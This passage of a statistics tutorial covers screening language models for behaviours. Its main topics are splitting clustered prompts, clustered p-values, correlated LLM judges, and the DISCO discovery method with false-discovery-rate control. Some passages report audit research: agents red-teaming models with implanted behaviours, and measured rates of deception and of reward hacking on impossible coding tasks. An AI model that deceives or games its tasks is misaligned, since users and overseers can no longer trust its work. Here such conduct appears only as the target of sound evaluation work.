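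Step 2 prevents leakage between the halves, because no test item shares a cluster with an item in the selection half. Step 3 gives the test the right standard error. Step 4 only makes the result depend less on the seed. Once every split gives a valid p-value, the earlier rules for combining p-values and controlling errors hold with clusters in place of items.

Steps 2 and 3 are both necessary. In the earlier example with 100 clusters of ten items, when the analyst corrected only the standard error, the best of 1,000 useless candidates still had an average z of 2.2 in the test half. Keeping clusters whole in the split brings that average to 0. But if the analyst then ignores the clusters when computing the standard error, z has a standard deviation of 1.9 instead of 1, and a test at the 0.001 level gives a false positive about 5% of the time.

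### Keeping clusters whole

*Unbiased Treatment Effect Estimation under Network Interference via Neighborhood-Excluded Cross-Fitting* (2026) defines cluster-level splitting as fixing the clusters first, then assigning each one independently and at random to a part of the data. With 60 templates as the clusters, this often gives uneven halves, such as 26 and 34, so it is better to pick exactly 30 at random for each half.

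Data should still be split by cluster when the standard errors are cluster-robust. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) trained models to predict the reward for 258,352 tasks from 24,923 requesters. The models explained 33% to 36% of the variance in held-out rewards when each requester's tasks were kept together, and 75% to 77% when tasks were split individually, probably because the models had learned about particular requesters. Both analyses clustered the standard errors by requester.

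*On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) proves that, in large samples, splitting clustered data as if the items were independent makes little difference when estimating one effect named in advance. This result doesn't carry over to screening. In the paper's setting, the other part of the data only supplies supporting predictions, which stabilize as the data grow. A screen uses that part to choose candidates, and its choice among useless ones depends on noise however large the sample is.

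Clusters can also be nested, and the split has to keep the largest related group together. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Its easier and harder templates come from the same 100 original questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) first split the templates separately within each difficulty level. In each split, 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 original questions in one part also appeared in the other at a different level. When Qiu redid the analysis by original question, the results for average accuracy hardly changed, but those for whether any of 16 attempts succeeded looked worse.

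### Computing a p-value from clusters

The simplest method is to average the scores within each test cluster and run a t-test on the averages. When clusters differ in size, this gives a small cluster as much weight as a large one. An analyst who wants to weight items equally can use the clustered standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language-model tests:

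SE = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²),

where n is the number of items and a deviation is an item's score minus the overall average. If the deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up before squaring and the standard error grows. To compare two models on the same prompts, the analyst applies the formula to the difference between their scores on each prompt.

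Another option is a mixed model, which estimates the variance between clusters directly. But in a simulation for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a mixed model fitted to weakly clustered yes-or-no scores sometimes estimated that variance as zero, so the software ignored the clusters without warning.

### How clustered are AI test sets?

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, examined 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and computed the Hopkins statistic:

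H = U / (U + W).

Here U is the total distance from randomly placed points to their nearest prompts, and W is the total distance from an equal number of randomly chosen prompts to their nearest neighbours. A value near 0.5 means the prompts are scattered at random, and a value near 1 means they are strongly clustered. The 15 values ranged from 0.609 for HarmBench's copyright prompts to 0.896 for world history questions in MMLU.

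This is weaker evidence than it looks. Embeddings of real sentences fill only a small part of the available space, so randomly placed points tend to be far from any prompt, which raises H even without distinct clusters. In addition, H measures similarity between prompts, while the design effect depends on similarity between scores.

Scores give more direct evidence. In 2024, Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models' scores with and without accounting for clustering. The clustered standard errors were 3.05 times as large as the unclustered ones on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. They were 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages. The table gives these ratios as design effects and adds other cases. For these three tests, we calculated the correlations as if all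 clusters were the same size.

| Test set | Cluster | Items per cluster | Correlation within clusters | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | Question | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code repository | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 |

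The last two rows apply Qiu's correlations to possible test designs. Qiu also drew many sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The standard deviation of a small mathematics model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals were almost equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

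These are mostly scores of a single model. The correlation for a screen's own measure may be quite different, so the analyst should estimate it from the selection half or from earlier data.

Published safety results often lack the information needed for such a correction. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. Of 328 harmful prompts, four led the model to give a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each produced five. About half of the responses to one of the four prompts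 were harmful, which suggests that responses to the same prompt were strongly related.

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers, including the Claude 2 report, and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none with information about dependence. Kaur also points out that when an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, the whole session is one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

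### The cost for 600 prompts in 60 templates

Suppose a researcher has ten prompts from each of 60 templates and puts 30 templates in each half. The selection half yields 20 candidates, so with a Bonferroni correction each needs a one-sided p-value of at most 0.0025. The researcher tests each candidate with a t-test on the 30 template averages in the other half. The table shows the chance of confirming a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations of a prompt's score, and the effect size needed for an 80% chance.

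| Correlation within templates | Independent prompts the 300 test prompts are worth | Chance of confirming an effect of 0.3 | Effect needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 98% | 0.23 |
| 0.022 | 250 | 95% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 76% | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 81 | 39% | 0.44 |
| 0.74 | 39 | 15% | 0.63 |

The first row shows that very little is lost by working with 30 averages if the prompts are unrelated. The loss in the other rows comes from the data, and ignoring the templates in the test would only hide it.

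Repeating the split doesn't recover this power. With a correlation of 0.3, a candidate that reaches the test half in every split passes the twice-the-median rule only about 22% of the time, compared with 39% for a single split, because the median p-value is usually too large.

More prompts from the same templates help only a little. With unlimited prompts per template, the 39% would rise only to about 50%. Spreading the 600 prompts over 120 templates would raise it to 72%, and using 600 different templates would raise it to 99%. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports the same pattern in real scores. With 100 templates, going from 10 to 20 problems per template reduced the standard error by only 3%. Halving it would take about 400 templates.

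### When there are few clusters

A sign-flip test shows most clearly how much a small number of clusters can establish. To compare two models, the analyst computes their average difference in each test cluster. If the models don't differ, each average is as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst therefore flips the signs of the averages in every possible combination, and the one-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as large as the observed total.

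With G clusters there are 2^G combinations, so the p-value can't be smaller than 2⁻ᴳ, and it is that small only if all the clusters show effects in the same direction. The table shows how many candidates a researcher can test at the 5% level before a Bonferroni correction makes a discovery impossible.

| Test clusters | Smallest p-value | Most candidates, single split | Most candidates, twice the median |
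|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 51 | 25 |
| 15 | 0.000031 | 1,638 | 819 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 52,428 | 26,214 |
| 30 | 0.00000000093 | 53 million | 26 million |

Thirty test clusters allow p-values small enough for almost any screen. With ten, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and reaching it requires all ten clusters to show an effect in the same direction. With ten prompts per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of 0.3, this happens in only 2% of datasets when the effect is 0.3 standard deviations, and in 60% when it is a full standard deviation.

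The sentiment screen needs a different version, because all sentences from one review usually share a label. The analyst can shuffle labels between whole reviews. Five positive and five negative test reviews allow 252 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004.

With 30 clusters, a random sample of the billion or so combinations of sign flips is enough, but as with shuffled labels, the sample's size limits how small the p-value can be. To reach 0.0025, the analyst needs at least 399 random combinations, and preferably several thousand. The paired test in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, flips the sign of each item's difference separately, so users should average within clusters first.

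The sign-flip test doesn't require clusters to have similar variances. According to *Network Cluster-Robust Inference* (2021), this is an advantage over the wild bootstrap, which is popular when there are few clusters but whose theory requires the clusters to be alike in certain ways. But if the null hypothesis is only that the average effect over all possible templates is zero, the sign-flip test also requires the effects of individual templates to be symmetric around zero. They aren't symmetric if a few templates trigger a behaviour strongly and the rest slightly suppress it.

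Normal approximations are less reliable here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small sets of clustered questions with right-or-wrong answers. Normal intervals, whether ordinary or clustered, contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favours that model because the data were simulated from it, but it generally did no worse than the normal intervals in further tests with mismatched assumptions. Its coverage is also an average over many possible true accuracies, so its output can't simply replace the valid p-values that the combining rules need.

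Resampling whole clusters doesn't solve the problem either. In Qiu's experiments, 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the figure was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, because differences between clusters can't be estimated from a single cluster. The figure was at least 93% in all of these designs when Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other data and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly. To use this method in a screen, the analyst would need such an estimate for every candidate.

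When there are extremely few clusters, it is best to report no result. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. The paper's checking procedure counts sentences instead of rows and rejected all 38 categories as too small. Splitting the nine sentences would leave four or five for testing, too few to confirm even one of two candidates after a Bonferroni correction.

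### Clusters that nobody labelled

Researchers who write templates know which prompts belong together, but those who collect prompts from users or the internet have to guess, usually by grouping similar embeddings. Llewellyn and colleagues do this with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every prompt on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Their model treats the number of clusters as unknown and averages over many possible values. On four sets of attack prompts, they found that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This calculation counts each cluster as one sample, which is right only if all the prompts in a cluster have the same success rate.

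Their corrected intervals are often narrower than the ordinary ones. For one model and one type of attack, the ordinary interval for the success rate ran from 0.22 to 0.40 and the corrected one from 0.24 to 0.28. This is because the model estimates the average over the clusters in the test set and doesn't allow for how much new clusters might differ. It therefore suits claims about only these clusters and can't replace step 3 for broader claims.

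The main difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the prompts into clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, explains that clusters that are too small lead to many false positives, while clusters that are too large reduce power and, when there are few of them, can also cause some false positives. One of its rules of thumb is to use whichever clustering level gives the largest standard error. Statistical tests can compare two levels, but according to the guide, using one to choose the level leads to too many false positives because the test sometimes misses real dependence.

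For a screen, we can turn the rule of thumb into a check over several levels of clustering. Agglomerative clusters are nested, so cutting the same tree at different heights might divide 600 prompts into 200, 60 or 20 groups. The analyst splits by the 20 coarsest groups, which also keeps the smaller ones whole, then computes a p-value on the test half at each of the three levels and keeps the largest. This p-value is valid in every split as long as one of the levels is right. The test half has about ten groups at the coarsest level, so a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below about 0.001. The analyst should form the groups from the prompts, without looking at scores, and use the same groups in all splits.

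### Prompts that belong to two groups

Suppose that each of 60 templates asks about the same ten topics, giving 600 prompts. Splitting by template leaves every topic in both halves, and splitting by topic does the same for templates. To separate both, the analyst can divide the templates and the topics into halves, select candidates on prompts from the first half of each, and test on prompts from the second half of each. Selection and testing then use 150 prompts each, and the other 300, which pair a template from one half with a topic from the other, go unused in that split. The test half has only five topics, so a sign-flip test by topic can't give a p-value below 0.03.

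It is often more sensible to limit the claim to the ten topics. If they are the only ones of interest, they aren't a random sample, and the analyst can keep all ten in both halves and split by template. Qiu illustrates the difference with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems sorted by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score just 58% of the time when each test set had only some of these categories, which then acted like clusters, and 99% of the time when every test set had the same mix.

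If the claim should also extend to new topics, the researcher needs more topics. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) includes a permutation test for two-way clusters, but five topics provide little information about topics in general, whichever test the researcher uses.

### Errors of a shared judge

Many screens use a language model to score the responses, and its errors can affect every cluster. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of evasive answers but also flags 30% of answers that aren't evasive. If 10% of a model's answers are evasive, the judge flags 36% of them all. This doesn't create a false difference between two models if the judge's error rates are the same for both. But an altered model may give shorter answers, and the judge may wrongly flag 35% of its non-evasive ones. The judge then flags 40.5% of the altered model's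 answers, although the true rate is still 10%. The false difference of 4.5 points appears on both sides of every split, and adding clusters makes it more significant.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such scores with error rates estimated from labelled examples. In the example, subtracting the false-flag rate of 0.30 from the reported 0.36, then dividing by the difference between the two flag rates (0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60), gives the true 10%. Using the same error rates for the altered model gives 17.5%, so the correction increases the false difference from 4.5 to 7.5 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that sharing one correction between models can reverse the direction of a comparison. The labelled examples should therefore include responses from both models, so that error rates can be estimated separately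 for each.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

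Part of this problem is ordinary clustering, because several judges' votes on one response are related. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the judges preferred the better ones. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of draws, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. The preference was real, so the extra significant results weren't false discoveries, but the same test would produce too many false discoveries if the null hypothesis were true. Averaging the votes on each item before step 3 fixes this.

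Splitting and testing by cluster doesn't fix a bias that the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A screen that relied on such judges could confirm "is wordier" in every split when the responses were merely longer. Detecting this requires a measurement with different errors, such as ratings of a random sample of test clusters by people who don't know which model wrote each response.

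## Testing candidates on newly generated prompts

The methods in the previous sections are all ways to get more out of a fixed set of items. A researcher who can still query the model can often avoid splitting by using all the existing responses to propose candidates, freezing the list, and testing it on new prompts.

Suppose a researcher has 400 independent prompts, and the selection step always yields 20 candidates. One of them has a real effect that gives an average z of 3 on 200 prompts. With one-sided tests and an FWER of 5%, a single split into equal halves confirms the effect 58% of the time. Using twice the median p-value over many splits confirms it 49% of the time, even if the candidate is selected in every split. Selecting candidates on all 400 prompts and testing them on 400 new ones confirms it 92% of the time. The same new responses can be used to test all 20 candidates. The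 new prompts also need new templates, to avoid the leak between related items.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, by David Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind, builds an automated search on this idea. They define a behaviour-discovery algorithm as one that sends at most B queries to a target model and returns a set of rejected null hypotheses. Each null hypothesis concerns a pattern, so one striking response doesn't count as a discovery. For example, a null hypothesis might be that at most 20% of the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words.

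### Agents that judge their own findings

Madras and colleagues first measured how often existing methods report patterns that aren't there. They used five tasks:

- Word Count: for which dishes does a model write a shorter recipe in English than in French more than 10% of the time?
- Hedging: on which contested topics does a model answer without any hedging words more than 33% of the time?
- Cats: which prompts make an image model draw a disproportionate number of cats of one colour?
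- Handedness: which prompts make it draw a disproportionate number of right-handed people?
- Symmetry: for which patterns does an image model complete a mirror image correctly more, or less, than 90% of the time?

Word Count ran with three different models as the discovery agent, which makes seven set-ups in all.

Self-report, the simplest of the five methods, consists of asking the target model to describe its own behaviour. Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over fixed categories, and repeated-sample probing uses fewer questions but repeats each one several times. In adaptive red teaming, the agent bases each batch of difficult queries on earlier responses. The investigator agent, which comes from *AuditBench* (2026), also keeps a log of everything it has seen. *AuditBench* tested such agents on 56 models with implanted behaviours. None of the five methods includes a statistical test.

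To check a finding, a fresh agent wrote 100 new prompts for it and computed a p-value. Findings with a p-value of 0.05 or less counted as true discoveries. This rule often misses small effects. If the baseline is 20% and the true rate is 25%, a test with 100 prompts gives a p-value of 0.05 or less only about 28% of the time. Madras and colleagues therefore preferred to estimate the FDR with Storey's estimator, which doubles the share of p-values above 0.5. It doubles the share because p-values are uniform when the true rate equals the baseline, so half of them are above 0.5. The estimator can overstate the FDR when the true rate is far from the baseline in the direction opposite to the finding, since nearly all p-values are then close to 1.

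The estimated false discovery rates of these methods were roughly 0.4 to 0.95, with estimates for individual set-ups ranging from 0.08 to 1.00. In one failed finding, self-report led to the claim that an image model completed fewer than 90% of complex patterns correctly, but the model got 99 of 100 right.

### Adding a test

Madras and colleagues then combined each method with e-BH. Half of the queries are used to find candidates and the other half to run new tests on them, and e-BH at 10% selects which candidates to report. The table shows results averaged over the seven set-ups, weighted equally.

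| Method | FDR alone | True discoveries alone | FDR with e-BH | True discoveries with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.82 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 1.33 |
| Uniform probing | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.62 | 2.37 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.48 | 3.36 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| Investigator agent | 0.38 | 3.81 | 0.05 | 2.75 |

The methods lose between 21% and 54% of their true discoveries, or 36% on average. Part of this loss comes from requiring stricter evidence, and part from the wrapped methods having only half as many queries left for the search.

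Some failures are not visible in the averages. On Handedness, the estimated FDR with e-BH was 0.29 for self-report, 0.21 for adaptive red teaming, 0.20 for repeated-sample probing and 0.17 for the investigator agent. It also exceeded 0.1 for self-report and the investigator agent on Cats, and for self-report and uniform probing on Symmetry. The first three Handedness estimates exceed 0.1 by more than the margin of error, but some of the others do not.

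Madras and colleagues suspect that the wrapped methods sometimes produced findings too vague to test properly. If a finding doesn't state its baseline, the discovery agent and the verifier may test different null hypotheses. One reported result suggests that this mismatch occurred even with a stated baseline. A model completed 100 of 100 circles correctly, and the verifier gave a p-value of 0.047 for the claim that its success rate exceeds 90%. The p-value would be about 0.00003 with a 90% baseline and roughly 0.047 with a 97% baseline.

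### How DISCO works

DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, searches and tests with the same queries. It works in rounds:

1. A selector agent picks a candidate that is still active or proposes a new one.
2. If the candidate is new, an agent fixes its test, direction and baseline before anyone writes a prompt.
3. A separate agent writes a batch of new prompts for the candidate. It sees the candidate's wording and the prompts already used for it, but no responses.
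4. The target model answers, a language model or a simple program scores the responses, and the test gives a p-value p.
5. The p-value becomes an e-value, κ × p^(κ−1), for a constant κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. DISCO multiplies the candidate's running e-value, which starts at 1, by this number.
6. DISCO freezes the candidate if the running e-value reaches a ceiling or the candidate has had its maximum number of rounds.
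7. When the query budget runs out, e-BH decides which candidates to report, using the number actually tested as the size of the family.

The running product is like the money held by a bettor who stakes all previous winnings on each new batch. If every batch is a fair bet under the null hypothesis, the product's expected value is at most 1.

In the cat task, suppose the null hypothesis is that at most 20% of images for some kind of prompt show orange cats. Nine orange cats in the first 20 images give a p-value of 0.010, which becomes an e-value of 5.0 with κ = 0.5. Eight in the next batch multiply it by 2.8, and ten in a third multiply it by 9.8, bringing the running value to about 137, above the ceiling of 50 used in the experiments. If the first batch had contained only four orange cats, the e-value would have been 0.65. The experiments dropped any candidate that fell below 0.99, so this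 one's remaining rounds would have gone to other candidates.

Sequential testing saves queries on clear cases. Ramdas and Wang make the general point that sequential procedures can be more efficient than those with a fixed sample size.

### Why the number of candidates is a problem

The e-BH threshold, K/(αk) for k discoveries at level α, rises with the number of candidates K. An agent with 20 rounds could test up to 20 candidates. If it tests only ten and four are strong, the threshold for four discoveries at α = 10% is 25 with K = 10 and 50 with K = 20. Using K = 10 makes discoveries easier, but the agent influences how many candidates are tested.

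An agent might test useless candidates one at a time, stop proposing new ones as soon as the latest e-value is large enough for one discovery, and spend the rest of its budget on candidates that have already failed. In the worst case, the Kth candidate has an e-value of 10K with probability 1/(10K) and 0 otherwise. Although each e-value is valid, over 20 candidates this agent reports a false discovery 31% of the time instead of the nominal 10%.

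DISCO prevents this by restricting what the selector sees. The selector gets the wording of earlier candidates, how many rounds each has had, and which of a few coarse bins its running e-value falls into. It never sees the responses. Two useless candidates with the same history of bins therefore have the same influence on the rest of the search, whatever their exact e-values. Madras and colleagues can then simulate useless candidates in advance and calculate their average e-value given the bins. With two bins, one below the ceiling and one above it, the guarantee is

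FDR ≤ α × E_A + K̄ × P_H.

E_A is the largest average e-value that a useless candidate that has stayed below the ceiling can have after any permitted number of rounds. P_H is the probability that a useless candidate reaches the ceiling, and K̄ is the maximum number of candidates the budget allows. For α = 0.05, K̄ = 30, κ = 0.2, a ceiling of 50 and three rounds, E_A is 0.75 and P_H is 0.0026. The bound is 0.0375 + 0.078, or about 0.12. With κ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 200, P_H falls to 0.00006 and the bound to 0.052. DISCO runs the final e-BH at an adjusted level to keep the FDR at its target.

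Finer bins give the selector more information but can weaken the guarantee. In one example with three bins, the bound was 0.28 for the same α of 0.05. The experiments used a tighter guarantee, calculated after the run from the observed bins. It limits the FDR to 10% provided that no useless candidate reaches the ceiling. The probability that one does was at most 4.1% on average in the text tasks and 2.3% in the image tasks, so the FDR bound without that condition is about 14% and 12% respectively.

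### What the guarantee assumes

Freezing candidates and hiding their exact e-values are rules that the software can enforce. The other two assumptions concern the data.

DISCO's simulations depend on how p-values are distributed when the null hypothesis is true. Adding a small random amount makes p-values from counts exactly uniform when the true rate equals the baseline. A candidate whose true rate is below the baseline has larger p-values. With two bins this does little harm, since such a candidate is less likely to reach the ceiling and E_A still can't exceed 1. If we knew only that the p-values were valid, the general bound would be α + K̄/ceiling, which is 0.5 for α = 0.1, 20 candidates and a ceiling of 50.

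The remaining assumption is that each response depends on the past only through its prompt. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show why this matters with an example in which two candidates are tested on fair coin tosses, and candidate B's data reveal each of candidate A's tosses one step early. A's running e-value is multiplied by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. After one toss, the analyst takes a second only if B's data show it will be heads. A's final value is then 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average is 1.25, but an e-value's expected value can be at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so A's final value is not an e-value.

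The same could happen in a screen if the researcher stored a pool of responses and scored them for one candidate before using them to test another. A fixed model that answers each new prompt without memory of earlier ones meets the assumption. If the assumption is in doubt, Wang and colleagues suggest a correction that holds whatever one candidate's data reveal about another's. The analyst replaces the running e-value with √M − 1, where M is the highest value it has reached. This weakens the evidence considerably, since a maximum of 100 becomes 9.

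### What DISCO found

Each run had a budget of 400 to 900 queries to the target model, in batches of 20 to 50. DISCO made an average of 7.0 true discoveries per run across the seven set-ups, compared with 4.3 for a version without bins that used the largest possible number of candidates in e-BH. DISCO's estimated FDR was at most 0.02 in every set-up, below the target of 0.1.

DISCO made the most true discoveries in Handedness (13.2) and the fewest in Symmetry (1.05). Symmetry had a budget of 400 queries in batches of 50, so the agent could test at most eight candidates. In Word Count, DISCO made 7.7, 3.1 or 6.0 true discoveries, depending on which model served as the agent.

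A much simpler rule did just as well in these tasks. It reports a candidate as soon as its running e-value exceeds 10, with no correction for the number of candidates. Like DISCO, it made 7.0 true discoveries per run, and its estimated FDR never exceeded 0.04. The case for DISCO is strongest when most of the agent's ideas are wrong. In a simulation with few real effects, the simpler rule failed to control the FDR, while DISCO stayed below its target.

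Hiding the responses from the selector didn't appear to hurt the search. A second version let the selector see everything, but its guarantee weakens if a candidate finishes just below the ceiling. If one of ten candidates ends at 40, the final e-BH has to run at 2.5% or less to keep a 10% target. This version made 5.3 true discoveries per run in the text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the version with three bins. The two were nearly equal in the image tasks.

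### Prompts from one generator

Newly generated prompts are not necessarily independent. In DISCO, one call to a language model writes a whole batch of prompts, and the test treats the batch as 20 or more separate observations. The assumption about memory doesn't cover this, because it concerns only whether responses are independent of the past once the prompts are given. A null hypothesis about an average rate also depends on how the prompts were chosen. The theorem by Wang and colleagues requires an e-value that is valid for every possible prompt, which a test of an average rate doesn't provide.

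Suppose an image model draws orange cats in 40% of autumn scenes and 10% of all others, and a third of the relevant prompts describe autumn. The overall rate equals the 20% baseline. If the generator gives all 20 prompts in a batch the same setting, a third of the batches consist entirely of autumn scenes. The chance of nine or more orange cats in a batch is then 13%, compared with 1% if the settings were independent, and with κ = 0.5 the average e-value of a batch is about 5.

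DISCO instructs its generator to vary the wording, subject and context, and gives it a list of earlier prompts to avoid. These instructions may not produce a batch that covers the settings in the right proportions. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics exercises and essay feedback written by models and by people. The models' texts scored 78% higher on similarity of wording and 51% higher on similarity of meaning, and prompting for diversity mostly changed surface features. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) found the same tendency in stories by ten models, and neither negative prompting nor changing the sampling temperature reduced it much. Neither study included audit prompts, so this evidence is indirect.

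Researchers can reduce the risk by drawing a setting for each prompt at random from a long list fixed in advance, or by treating each call to the generator as a cluster.

A finding can also hold for prompts from one generator but not another. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. Their verification can't detect it because the model that made the discovery also wrote the 100 new prompts.

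Other audits show that the effect can be large. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-5.5 avoided deception in 120 conversations with a simulated user. The rate was 82% when Grok 4.3 played the user and above 90% when GPT-5.5 did. Reruns with the same user ranged from 82% to 87%. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) changed only the background material given to the auditing model. For one pair of auditor and target, transcripts of earlier tests raised the average score for reward hacking (cheating on impossible coding tasks) from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. For another pair, an example codebase lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3.

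*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Replacing the model that wrote the scenarios lowered the measured rate of a behaviour from 99.5% to 97.7% with one judge, and from 96.0% to 89.6% with another. But that audit steered the target towards the behaviour, so the scenarios could make little difference to the rate.

Using existing prompts instead of generating new ones for the audit doesn't remove the problem either. Pope and colleagues used fixed prompt collections and checked each validated description on other groups of prompts. For the model with ten edited facts, the average AUC in the largest collection fell from 0.626 within a description's own group to 0.571 elsewhere, losing over 40% of its margin above chance (0.5).

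A researcher who wants a broader claim can test each candidate with two or more generators and keep the smallest e-value or the largest p-value. Passing then means the behaviour appears with every generator tried. It gives little evidence about generators in general, for the same reason that results from two clusters give little evidence about other clusters.

### New prompts or repeated splits

Repeated splits take less work for the sentiment screen because new sentences would need human labels. For the model comparison, it is less work to generate new prompts, since a frozen list of descriptions needs only one round of ratings. DISCO takes even less work, but it tests dozens of candidates at most.

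Testing on new prompts also gives researchers more freedom in how they choose candidates. A person can read the old responses for a week, write down 20 suspicions and test them once on the new prompts. The multi-split procedure needs a selection step that software can rerun, because nobody can repeat that week of reading for each of 50 random splits.

Repeated splitting is better if two analysts with the same data need to report the same list. Two DISCO runs may propose different candidates, and controlling the FDR in each run doesn't make their lists agree. However, anyone with access to the model can use 100 new queries to check whether a particular finding replicates.

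Some data can't be generated again:

- User logs show what people actually asked. Prompts written by a language model would answer a different question, though a researcher may be able to wait for next month's logs and test on those.
- Human-labelled sets can grow only as fast as people can label new items.
- Incident records describe rare failures in real use. New queries can show that a model is capable of such a failure, but not what distinguished the recorded cases.
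- Once a developer retires a model and no one else has its weights, only the stored responses remain. Its successor is a different model.

In these cases the researcher has to split the existing data instead, by user, source or incident where items are related. If the data are logs and the model is still available, the researcher can choose candidates from the logs and test them on new prompts, as long as the claim is about how the model responds to such prompts and not how often users encountered the behaviour.

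## Checking a screen with known nulls and planted effects

The guarantees so far depend on assumptions that a real pipeline may not meet. Related items may end up in both halves, a matching rule may depend on test results, or someone may have forgotten a correction. A researcher can check for these faults by running the whole pipeline, from selection to the final list, on data where the right answer is known. In a null run, no candidate has a real effect, so every discovery is false. In a planted run, the researcher adds effects of known size and counts how many the pipeline finds.

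### How many null runs are enough?

In a null run, every discovery is false, so the FDR equals the FWER. The proportion of null runs with at least one discovery therefore estimates both.

It takes many clean runs to show that the true rate is low. If the rate is r, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the upper 95% limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 20 clean runs, the rate could still be 14%. It takes 59 clean runs to get the limit below 5%, or 93 runs if one of them produces a discovery. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use about 3/n as the limit when n is above 30.

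A pipeline with an error rate of exactly 5% would complete 59 null runs without a discovery only about 5% of the time, so a few discoveries don't prove that something is wrong. Discoveries in four or more of 20 null runs would be suspicious, since a 5% rate produces that many only 1.6% of the time. However, 20 runs can be too few to detect a moderate fault. In a simulation for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uncorrected tests of all six pairs among four equally good models gave at least one false positive about 19% of the time. At that rate, four or more of 20 null runs would have a discovery only about 54% of the time.

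Null runs are expensive for the model comparison. Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 generating and testing each description, so a null run with 200 descriptions would cost about $18. With 50 splits in each run, 59 null runs would cost about $53,000. Checking a single split per run is cheaper, and it is enough because the median rule holds at the 5% level if each split gives a corrected p-value of 0.025 or less in at most 2.5% of null datasets. Showing this takes 119 single-split null runs with no such p-value, which would cost about $2,100.

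### Comparing a model with itself

The simplest null run for the model comparison samples two sets of responses from the original model and labels one "altered". Any description that passes is a false discovery.

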